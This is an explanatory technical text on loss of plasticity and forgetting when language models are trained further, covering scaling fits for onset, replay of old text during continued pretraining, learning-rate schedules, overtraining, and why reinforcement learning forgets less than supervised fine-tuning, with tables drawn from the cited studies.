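| Parameters | Measured onset (blocks) | Fitted onset (blocks) | Measured onset (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 | 80 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 | 90 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 270 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 | 270 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 310 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 590 |

According to the formula, doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77 per cent. For one billion parameters it gives

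T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (10⁹)^0.8269 ≈ 360 blocks

or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, it gives about 9 trillion. The paper concludes that scale postpones the loss of plasticity with diminishing returns but can't prevent it.

The estimate for a one-billion-parameter model is very uncertain, because that model is three times the size of the largest one tested and the estimate is based on eight scattered points. A standard 95 per cent prediction interval calculated from those points runs from about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens. The exponent is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, which would mean that doubling the model's size doubles the onset, with no diminishing returns.

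A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, though it does worse at predicting a point left out of the fit. At one billion parameters, the line gives 372 blocks, almost the same as the power law's estimate, but at seven billion it gives 12.6 trillion tokens and the power law gives 9 trillion. Deciding between the two would require much larger models.

### Decline on unchanging data

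The models become worse at learning even without abrupt switches between languages, though switching probably speeds up the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest sizes on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also became worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 27-million-parameter model, the score became worse than on the first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

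In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) also found that abrupt changes worsen the loss of plasticity. When they replaced sudden switches between tasks with gradual ones, for example by mixing a growing share of the new task into the old one, networks lost much less plasticity across four artificial benchmarks. They suggest that when the task changes slowly, the best weights also move slowly, so training can follow them instead of getting stuck far from them.

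Networks can become worse at learning even when their data changes gradually. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units to imitate a network with 100, changing one part of the input at a time. Error fell at first, then rose for all six types of unit they tried. Such a small network can't fit all the data at once and has to keep adjusting, so this result may be weak evidence about large networks.

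### Looking for a warning sign

Detecting the decline early from a measurement inside the network would take less compute than repeatedly training the network on Vietnamese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried several such measurements, but none matched the decline in every model.

Average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while its Vietnamese score was still improving. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for twelve cycles after the score had begun to worsen.

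They also counted dormant units, those with at most 1 per cent of their layer's average activity. More than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its fifth cycle with no further rise in dormant units. They also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text and others came to focus on a few tokens, but neither change consistently accompanied the decline.

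*Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a measure based on how much a network can reduce its loss when it trains on random labels, and reports that it predicts later learning better than existing measures do. Random labels contain no pattern to transfer, so the test measures a network's ability to change separately from its useful prior knowledge. The Vietnamese test can't fully separate the two. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not use this measure, so it's unclear whether it would have tracked the decline in their models.

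### Long pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Developers often pretrain small language models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of computing power. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects later training. They took versions of the open language model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions.

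Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B always improved with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on standard tests of general ability. It performed only as well as a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, but they did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion.

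One explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Researchers trained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The noise did more damage to the models that had trained for longer.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct multiplier is c. Before learning, both weights are zero and the squared error, for an input of 1, is c². After learning, both weights equal √c and the error is zero. Adding independent noise with variance v to each weight changes the expected error to c² + v² for the untrained network and 2cv + v² for the trained one.

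When v = 0.1, learning a strong pattern (c = 1) cuts the error after noise from 1.01 to 0.21, but learning a weak pattern (c = 0.1) raises it from 0.02 to 0.03. Networks of this kind tend to learn strong patterns first, so late in training they may add patterns that do more harm than good once the network is disturbed.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as another case of plasticity loss and note that it appears in OLMo-1B at around the size and token count their formula predicts. But a fine-tuned model can score worse because it learned less or because it forgot more. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on six datasets, using the step size that worked best for each new task. Long pretraining eventually worsened performance on general text for four of the datasets but on the new task for only two, so forgetting seems to explain more of the damage than slower learning.

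*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they both learn and forget faster. It attributes this to the shrinking learning rate at the end of pretraining, rather than to the amount of text alone. If the loss around the best weights is ½se², where e is the distance from them and s is the sharpness, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies e by 1 − ηs. Training is therefore stable only when s is below 2/η. A smaller learning rate lets the model settle where the loss is sharper, so a later weight change of the same size raises the loss more.

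Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied were trained at a constant step size that was reduced only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the step size began to shrink, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they did not measure how well the fine-tuned models performed on new instructions.

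Shrinking steps can't explain the Zyphra results, because those models trained at a constant step size after a brief warm-up in each block. The two studies may have found different problems, with learning slowing slightly in one and models growing more fragile in the other. Not every series of updates slows learning much. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when language models were fine-tuned on one task after another, later tasks were only mildly harder to fit.

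Changes to pretraining may help with either problem. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. The usual strength is 0.1, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used. For a one-billion-parameter model given 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 produced the lowest pretraining loss of the values tried, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead recommends keeping the step size constant, and its experiments include one-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

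How fine-tuning starts also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch from general text to instructions with a gradual switch, and with replaying general text throughout. For models that had already had very long pretraining, both alternatives reduced the damage from overtraining while keeping strong performance on the new task.

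## A language model trained further on newer text

A language model learns nothing about events after its training text ends, and a model trained mostly on English is poor at other languages. Developers can address either problem by retraining the model from scratch on old and new text together, or by continuing pretraining, which means resuming next-word training on new text from the existing weights. The new text itself supplies the correct next words, so error signal is plentiful. But unlike an ad-click predictor, a language model still needs most of what it learned from its old data, even though some of that data is out of date.

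### Raising the learning rate again

Developers usually raise the learning rate, or step size, at the start of pretraining and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak. As in the one-weight model of ad appeal, large steps bring the weights near their targets quickly, and small ones then average out the noise. But small steps make a model slow to change. If the target in the one-weight model jumps, the weight closes half the gap in 7 steps at a step size of 0.1 and in 69 steps at 0.01.

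Developers therefore often "re-warm" the learning rate, raising it for the new text and then lowering it again. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model with 405 million parameters in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They first trained the model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection from 2020. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

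On both kinds of new text, raising the learning rate tenfold to its old peak and then lowering it again gave a lower loss than holding it constant at either value. Holding it at the low value caused the least forgetting, but the model also learned the least German. The length of the warm-up made little difference after 50 billion tokens, although skipping the warm-up caused a brief spike in the loss.

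Re-warming the learning rate does some damage even when the data stay the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the rate and kept training on the Pile, the loss on Pile text rose by up to 0.1. The one-weight model behaves similarly. Raising its step size from 0.01 to 0.1 makes its long-run squared error about ten times larger, although the target hasn't moved. When they trained the language model on SlimPajama instead, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.35. Doubling the peak rate raised these increases to 0.2 with the Pile and 0.45 with SlimPajama. At both peak rates, the new text accounts for an extra 0.25.

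Lowering the learning rate again removes the noise that large steps add, but it can't restore what the new text has overwritten. At the end of training on SlimPajama, the loss on the Pile was still 0.27 above its original value.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a schedule that needs no re-warming. It holds the learning rate at a moderate constant value and lowers it only on a copy of the model, when developers want a version to use. The next update starts from the model saved before the rate came down. On three successive portions of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated re-warming and caused negligible forgetting. They did not test it on text that differed from the original data.

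### How much old text to replay

Developers mix old text into the new to prevent the remaining forgetting, just as Hetherington and Seidenberg mixed in old sums. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the update, and the table gives the losses afterwards.

| Replayed share | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
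|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on everything | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Training on German raised the loss on Pile text by 1.39, far more than training on newer English did. The probability the model gave to the correct next token of Pile text therefore fell, on a geometric average, to a quarter of what it had been. Replaying 1 per cent, or 2 billion tokens, prevented about half of the rise in loss. The same share prevented two thirds of the much smaller rise caused by SlimPajama.

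Larger shares of old text helped less and less per token. Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5 per cent for SlimPajama and 25 per cent for German. Averaged over old and new text, the updated models' losses were 2.37 for SlimPajama and 1.75 for German, compared with 2.35 and 1.75 for models retrained on all the text. Although the German averages were equal, the updated model's loss was 0.09 lower on German and 0.07 higher on the Pile.

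Retraining took 600 billion tokens for the English pair and 500 billion for English and German. The updates took 300 and 200 billion, saving 50 and 60 per cent of the compute. These savings apply only if the original model already exists, because a developer starting from scratch would use the same number of tokens either way.

The result also held for a model with about 10 billion parameters, which Ibrahim and colleagues updated on SlimPajama with 5 per cent replay. Its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for the retrained model, and its average score on 13 standard tests was 47.7, compared with 48.0. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 28.8 per cent, while the retrained model scored 37.8 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data was the cause. They trained each model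 only once, so chance may explain part of the gap.

### The budget for 100 billion new tokens

How much training replay adds depends on what the percentage refers to. If replay makes up a share r of all training tokens, and the model must still see 100 billion new tokens, it trains on 100/(1 − r) billion tokens in total.

| Replayed share of all tokens | New tokens (billion) | Replayed tokens (billion) | Total (billion) |
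|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5.3 | 105.3 |
| 25% | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 200 |

For a given model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the update uses all 100 billion new tokens, making replay 5 per cent of the total adds about a twentieth to the compute, and making it 50 per cent doubles the compute. If the total is instead fixed at 100 billion, as in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, 50 per cent replay requires no extra compute but leaves half the new text unused. If the percentage is relative to the new tokens alone, "50 per cent replay" means a total of 150 billion tokens.

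Even with a lot of replay, an update can take less training than starting again. For a model that has already trained on 300 billion tokens, retraining from scratch on the old and new text together would take 400 billion. That is twice as many tokens as an update with 50 per cent replay and nearly four times as many as one with 5 per cent.

### Eleven years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated updating a model every month for years, rather than in a single large update. It used 114 collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. In the longest runs, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 110 billion tokens from the first collection, then on about 2.9 billion tokens in each later round.

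One replay rule gave every month seen so far an equal share of each round's tokens. By the last round, this left only about 26 million tokens for the newest month. Another rule always gave the newest month half the tokens and divided the rest equally among the earlier months.

Li and colleagues compared each model's loss on each month's pages with that of a model retrained in 2024 on all the months. On pages older than the model's latest update, the loss was on average 0.082 higher without replay. Lowering the peak learning rate from one round to the next reduced this gap to 0.058, replaying old text as half of the training data reduced it to 0.007, and doing both eliminated it. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced it only to 0.055. The model without replay did best on the newest month, where its loss was 0.027 lower than that of the model trained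 with both measures.

Without replay, the best peak learning rate for the monthly rounds was one-thirtieth of the rate in the initial training, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the original peak. Li and colleagues think the difference arose because their updates were smaller and more frequent. A round of 2.9 billion tokens leaves the model little time to recover from a large re-warming.

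The monthly updates also used less compute than periodic retraining. Training seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the 440 billion used for the updated model. The updated model nearly matched the retrained series on old pages and beat it on current ones, partly because each retrained model could go up to two years without an update. But the last retrained model took only 220 billion tokens, so a company that needs only a 2024 model would use less compute by waiting and training once.

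The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. The next table gives the gap from the 2024 model on material from the same period as the model being tested, so lower is better.

| Material | No replay | Half old text | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
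| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Web pages collected before 2016 were the most useful for mathematical answers, which don't go out of date. NumPy, a numerical computing library, dates from the 1990s according to the paper, and the older collections cover it best. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, came out in 2016, so replaying pages from earlier years fills the training data with text that can't mention it. Replay even worsened the loss on documentation for older versions of PyTorch, so old web pages are not always the best way to protect old knowledge about a subject.

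Some knowledge needs little deliberate replay because it keeps appearing on new web pages. Models trained without replay remained competitive on Wikipedia facts that had not changed. With falling peak learning rates, adding replay reduced the gap on earlier months only from 0.010 to 0.007. A model's loss on a month's facts was often lowest years after it trained on that month's pages.

These results suggest keeping a high share of old text for stable subjects and a low share for fast-changing software, but a general model has to handle both. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to the training documents. A date could let the model keep both the old and new versions of a command, since it would indicate which one applies.

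### A formula for forgetting

Companies also fine-tune models on collections much smaller than a web crawl, such as their own documents. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) studied how much general text to mix in during fine-tuning. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text. The fine-tuning data included 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text, and general text made up 0 to 5 per cent of the mixture.

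They stopped each of the 1,500 runs at the point where the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, and recorded the loss on general text there. They fitted it with

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here L₀ is the loss on general text before fine-tuning, D is the number of available fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of general text in the mixture. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting increases with D because a larger collection takes longer to learn, and the longer training moves the model further from its starting point. Forgetting decreases with N, perhaps because a large model has room for new material alongside the old.

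The constant B measures how much the general text helps. For scientific papers B is 544, so a 1 per cent share of general text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. For generated mathematics problems, which look very different from web pages, B is 9,135, and the same share has the same effect as making the model 92 times larger. The table gives the rise in loss that the formula predicts for the smallest model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. The figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

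| Fine-tuning text | No general text | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

For the largest model, fine-tuning on scientific papers without general text raises the predicted loss by only 0.11. About half of that is E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. If they are right, training only on general text would also raise the loss a little, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the learning rate on the Pile.

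Mixing in 1 per cent of general text hardly changed the loss on the new text, and sometimes lowered it when the new text was scarce. It also required very little data, only about 600,000 general tokens by the stopping point in one run. But with large fine-tuning datasets, repeating a small stock of general text too many times made the model overfit to it and weakened the protection against forgetting.

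The formula's average error was 0.49 per cent of the total loss. If the loss is 3, the error is about 0.015, which is small compared with a rise of 0.68 but not with a rise of 0.08. The formula also predicted the results of the two largest models from those of the three smallest, with an error of 0.83 per cent. It has not been shown to hold for the 200 billion tokens of German that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which is more than 6,000 times the largest collection here. In that case, 1 per cent replay still left the loss on the Pile 0.66 above its original value.

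### Timing replay by how far the weights have moved

A fixed share spreads replay evenly over training, although the model may change much faster at some points than at others. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates replay early in each new task. Its schedule comes from studies of human memory, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so reviews after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days work well.

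Their method converts days into training time by adding up the size of every weight update. The total over the first 24 steps counts as one day. Suppose each of those steps moves the weights by 0.1, so that a day is a movement of 2.4. The review on day 7 then comes when the total reaches 16.8, which happens at step 168 if the steps stay the same size, or at step 312 if they shrink to 0.05 after the first day.

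At each review, the model trains on stored examples from earlier tasks. A penalty also pulls its weights towards the values they had at the end of the previous task, more strongly when recent updates have been large.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 5 or 15 language tasks. They stored 2 per cent of the old training data and trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. The table gives the final scores for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over all tasks in a sequence.

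| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| VBM, spaced replay timed by steps | 71.5 | 68.1 | 41.3 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| All tasks trained together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

The paper reports a 2.8-point gain for FOREVER over SSR, which it calls the strongest replay method, but VBM scored higher than SSR in the same paper. FOREVER's gain over VBM averages 1.2 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, FOREVER scored 50.6 on the text-generation tasks and VBM scored 49.0.

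Other experiments tested the method's parts separately, using one ordering of the text-generation tasks. The full method scored 42.5. Timing the reviews by step count rather than movement reduced the score to 41.3, while removing the penalty reduced it to 39.9. With the same amount of replay, equal spacing scored 40.9 and a reversed schedule that put the longest gaps first scored 37.2. Early replay and the penalty therefore mattered more than measuring time by movement.

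The total movement is also only a rough guide to forgetting. If a weight moves up by 1 and back down by 1, the total rises by 2 although the weight hasn't changed. If a higher learning rate doubled every update in a run, the length of a day would double too, so replay would come at the same steps even if the model had forgotten more. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't track forgetting directly.

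### Replaying what the model has started to forget

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting directly in *Replay on Demand* and test their method on continued pretraining with much larger models. They score each old passage by how much its loss has risen since the update began. They score each new passage by how far its loss exceeds that of a specialist model trained beforehand on only the new text. At each step, the model being updated trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidate passages.

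Suppose the model's loss on a new legal passage is 2.0 and the specialist's is 1.7, so the passage scores 0.3. An old passage whose loss has risen from 2.3 to 2.4 scores 0.1, so the legal passage comes first. Once the model's loss on the legal passage has fallen to 1.75, its score is 0.05 and the old passage takes priority. All the old passages score zero at the start, so training replays them only after the model's loss on them has risen.

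On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as one with a fixed replay share of 10 per cent, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. When the same model learned German, replay settled at about 24 per cent of training and went mainly to the kinds of knowledge that German training damaged most. Fixed shares reduced forgetting for all kinds of knowledge, including those with little forgetting to prevent.

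Thede and colleagues report results at least as good as those from the best fixed shares for models of up to 35 billion parameters. For the largest models, they reused selections made with smaller ones. The advantage on general tests was smaller for Qwen3.5, a model family whose original training data aren't public. Its replay text came from another model's training data, which may not cover the same abilities.

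The methods compared train on the same number of tokens but use different amounts of compute. To score passages, the model must read twice as many as it trains on. By the usual estimate, reading a passage takes a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring adds about two thirds to the compute for each step. Training the specialist takes still more. A developer could instead use that extra compute to train on all the old and new passages. When the 12-billion-parameter model was trained this way in the paper's tests, on about twice as many tokens, it forgot slightly less but learned the new text less well.

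Two other studies support choosing replayed text with care. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) finds that a 10 per cent replay share preserves a substantial amount of earlier knowledge, and that replaying a wider range of facts in the same number of tokens reduces forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a separate review schedule for each example, because uniform replay can repeat examples the model still remembers and miss those it is likely to forget.

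## A language model taught a new skill by example or by trial

A developer who wants a language model to answer chemistry questions can train it on worked answers, or let it attempt the questions and reward correct answers. The first method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the second is reinforcement learning (RL). With either method, the inputs shift towards chemistry while the correct answers to older questions stay the same, so any loss of older skills is damage. In experiments from 2025, RL did much less of this damage than SFT, even when both taught the new skill equally well. In studies from 2026, however, some RL models forgot a lot and some SFT models forgot little.

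### Copying answers and scoring attempts

Both methods change log P(y), the log of the probability that the model gives to an answer y, but they average over different answers:

SFT loss = −average of log P(y), over answers supplied with the training data

RL loss = −average of A(y) × log P(y), over answers the model has just produced

A(y) is the advantage, which compares an attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method, has the model answer each question many times and compares each reward with the group's average. If 16 of 64 attempts are right, and right attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. A right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

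RL can strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes gives. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 64 attempts will fail 53 per cent of the time. When they all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. SFT can teach an answer that the model would never find by itself.

### Equal skill, unequal forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on mathematics, chemistry and tool use (calling the right software function). They also taught OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, to pick up a can in a simulator.

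SFT needs complete worked answers. The team took these from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept only those with a correct final result. In RL, the model received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

Six standard tests then measured the language model's older skills, including common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The robot's old skill was opening and closing drawers. None of these tests measured safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, which further training can also weaken.

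A method can seem to forget less because it has learned less, as happened when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network saw each digit task only once. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-skill scores that each method reached at the same accuracy on the new task. As new-task accuracy rose, those scores stayed nearly level with RL but fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in old-skill scores, while in chemistry and tool use most of the drop came as the model approached its highest accuracy. SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

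The team also looked for changes inside the models by checking which Wikipedia paragraphs each one represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the original model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well.

These experiments compare a model's own answers with those of other models, which word and lay out their solutions differently. So they can't show whether supervised fine-tuning itself causes forgetting, or does so only when its examples are far from what the model would have written.

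### A digit task with many right labels

To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network and a task with many correct solutions. Given a handwritten digit, the network had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. They first trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

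One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. At the same accuracy, the model again forgot less with RL than with either version of SFT.

The team then built "oracle labels". For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity, and drew a label at random in proportion to the remaining probabilities. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL. The choice of labels therefore explained the difference in this task, and SFT did well when its labels agreed with what the network already tended to output.

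The original training explains why the labels mattered so much. It had taught the network to choose at random among labels of the right parity, so an ideal network would already give each even label a probability of 0.2 for an image of a 4. This network would not have to change to match the oracle labels, but it would have to move 80 per cent of its probability onto one label to match the all-zeros labels.

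Across hundreds of runs per method, forgetting followed how far the network's predictions on the digits had moved. The measure was KL divergence, defined for two distributions p and q as

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

with the original network as p and the fine-tuned one as q. A quadratic curve in this quantity had an R² of 0.96, which means it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. SFT and RL runs lay on the same curve. With the two networks swapped in the formula, R² was 0.93. For measures of weight change, it was only 0.34 to 0.58, which supports the view that weights can move a long way without any forgetting.

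In the language models, R² was 0.71, so the curve left 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. The result is still useful because a developer can measure KL divergence on the new task without any old data.

They also tested the popular explanation that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, many weights stayed the same only because of bfloat16, a number format that can round away small updates. The next bfloat16 value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

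### The model's own answers

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Either difference could reduce forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chemistry model in four ways to separate their effects.

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current attempts | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
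| Fixed answers from other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce has the model attempt each question and trains it only on its correct answers. SimPO trains the model to prefer a supplied right answer to a supplied wrong one. The result depended on whether the model produced the answers itself or was given them, and adding wrong answers made little difference. This contradicts a 2025 study by Song Lai and colleagues, which attributed RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers. But the test covered only one task and did not include RL methods that reuse attempts from earlier versions of the model.

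### Why rewarding attempts favours small changes

Suppose a question has three right answers. Before fine-tuning, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 0.5. If we discard the wrong answer and keep the rest in proportion, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each has doubled, so KL(new ‖ base) is log 2, or 0.69. A model that always gives the least likely right answer is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0.

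Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution has the lowest KL(new ‖ base) of any solution that is always right. They describe each RL update as a step towards the model's current distribution with the wrong answers removed. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a series of these updates ends at the always-right solution closest to the base model. SFT moves the model towards the answers in its examples, which may be the most common right answer or the rarest.

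The theorem concerns KL(new ‖ base), but the measured law uses KL(base ‖ new), which is infinite whenever the new model rules out an answer that the base model sometimes gave. In the table, the new model still gives the wrong answer with probability 0.01, so the divergence stays finite.

| New behaviour | Right answers: common, less common, rare | KL(new ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|
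| Old proportions | 0.59, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.88, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| Nearly always the common answer | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.06 | 2.09 |
| Often the rare answer | 0.19, 0.20, 0.60 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
| Nearly always the rare answer | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 2.78 | 3.23 |

Keeping the old proportions is best in both directions. But measured in the first direction, a model that nearly always gives the common answer is closer to the base than one that often gives the rare answer, while in the second it is further away. A proof about one direction therefore supports the law about the other but doesn't prove it.

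The second row comes from following RL's exact gradient in very small steps, with a separate adjustable score for each answer. A common answer comes up more often, so its score rises faster, and the proportions shift towards it. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each update nearly reaches its target before the next begins, or at least that the shortfalls add up to a finite total. Small steps break that condition here. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the theorem's geometric assumptions. RL doesn't end at the closest point to the base model, though it still ends much closer than SFT on the rare answer would.

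### Errors that build up in long tasks

An older argument for training a learner on its own attempts is that it learns the new task better. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed learners that imitate an expert, such as a car that learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show only situations that the driver reached. After one mistake, the car may be in a position that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another.

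If a learner has a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it will spend an average of about 5 steps in failure over a 100-step task. Over 200 steps, the average is about 19, nearly four times as many, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more time left after it. In general, the expected loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

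In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. The learner then trains on those corrections along with the earlier data. If it learns to recover within three steps of a mistake, the expected number of failed steps is about 0.3 in a 100-step task and 0.6 in a 200-step task, so failed steps increase only in proportion to the task's length.

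A language model faces the same problem when it writes a long solution, since each token depends on those before it. RL trains the model on its own partly wrong solutions, but a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show where a solution went wrong, as DAgger's expert would. The 2011 argument explains why training on a learner's own attempts can teach a long task better. It doesn't address forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues compare models that have learned the task equally well.

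### RL over a series of tasks

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL did cause substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the original model did poorly, because a model may easily retain a task that its pretraining data already covered.

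The table gives results, as percentages, for the 4-billion-parameter version. The last column is the average over 11 tests of general ability, on which the original model averaged 59.5.

| Method | Each task just after training on it | All five tasks at the end | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a later RL method | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
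| CPO, the paper's method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

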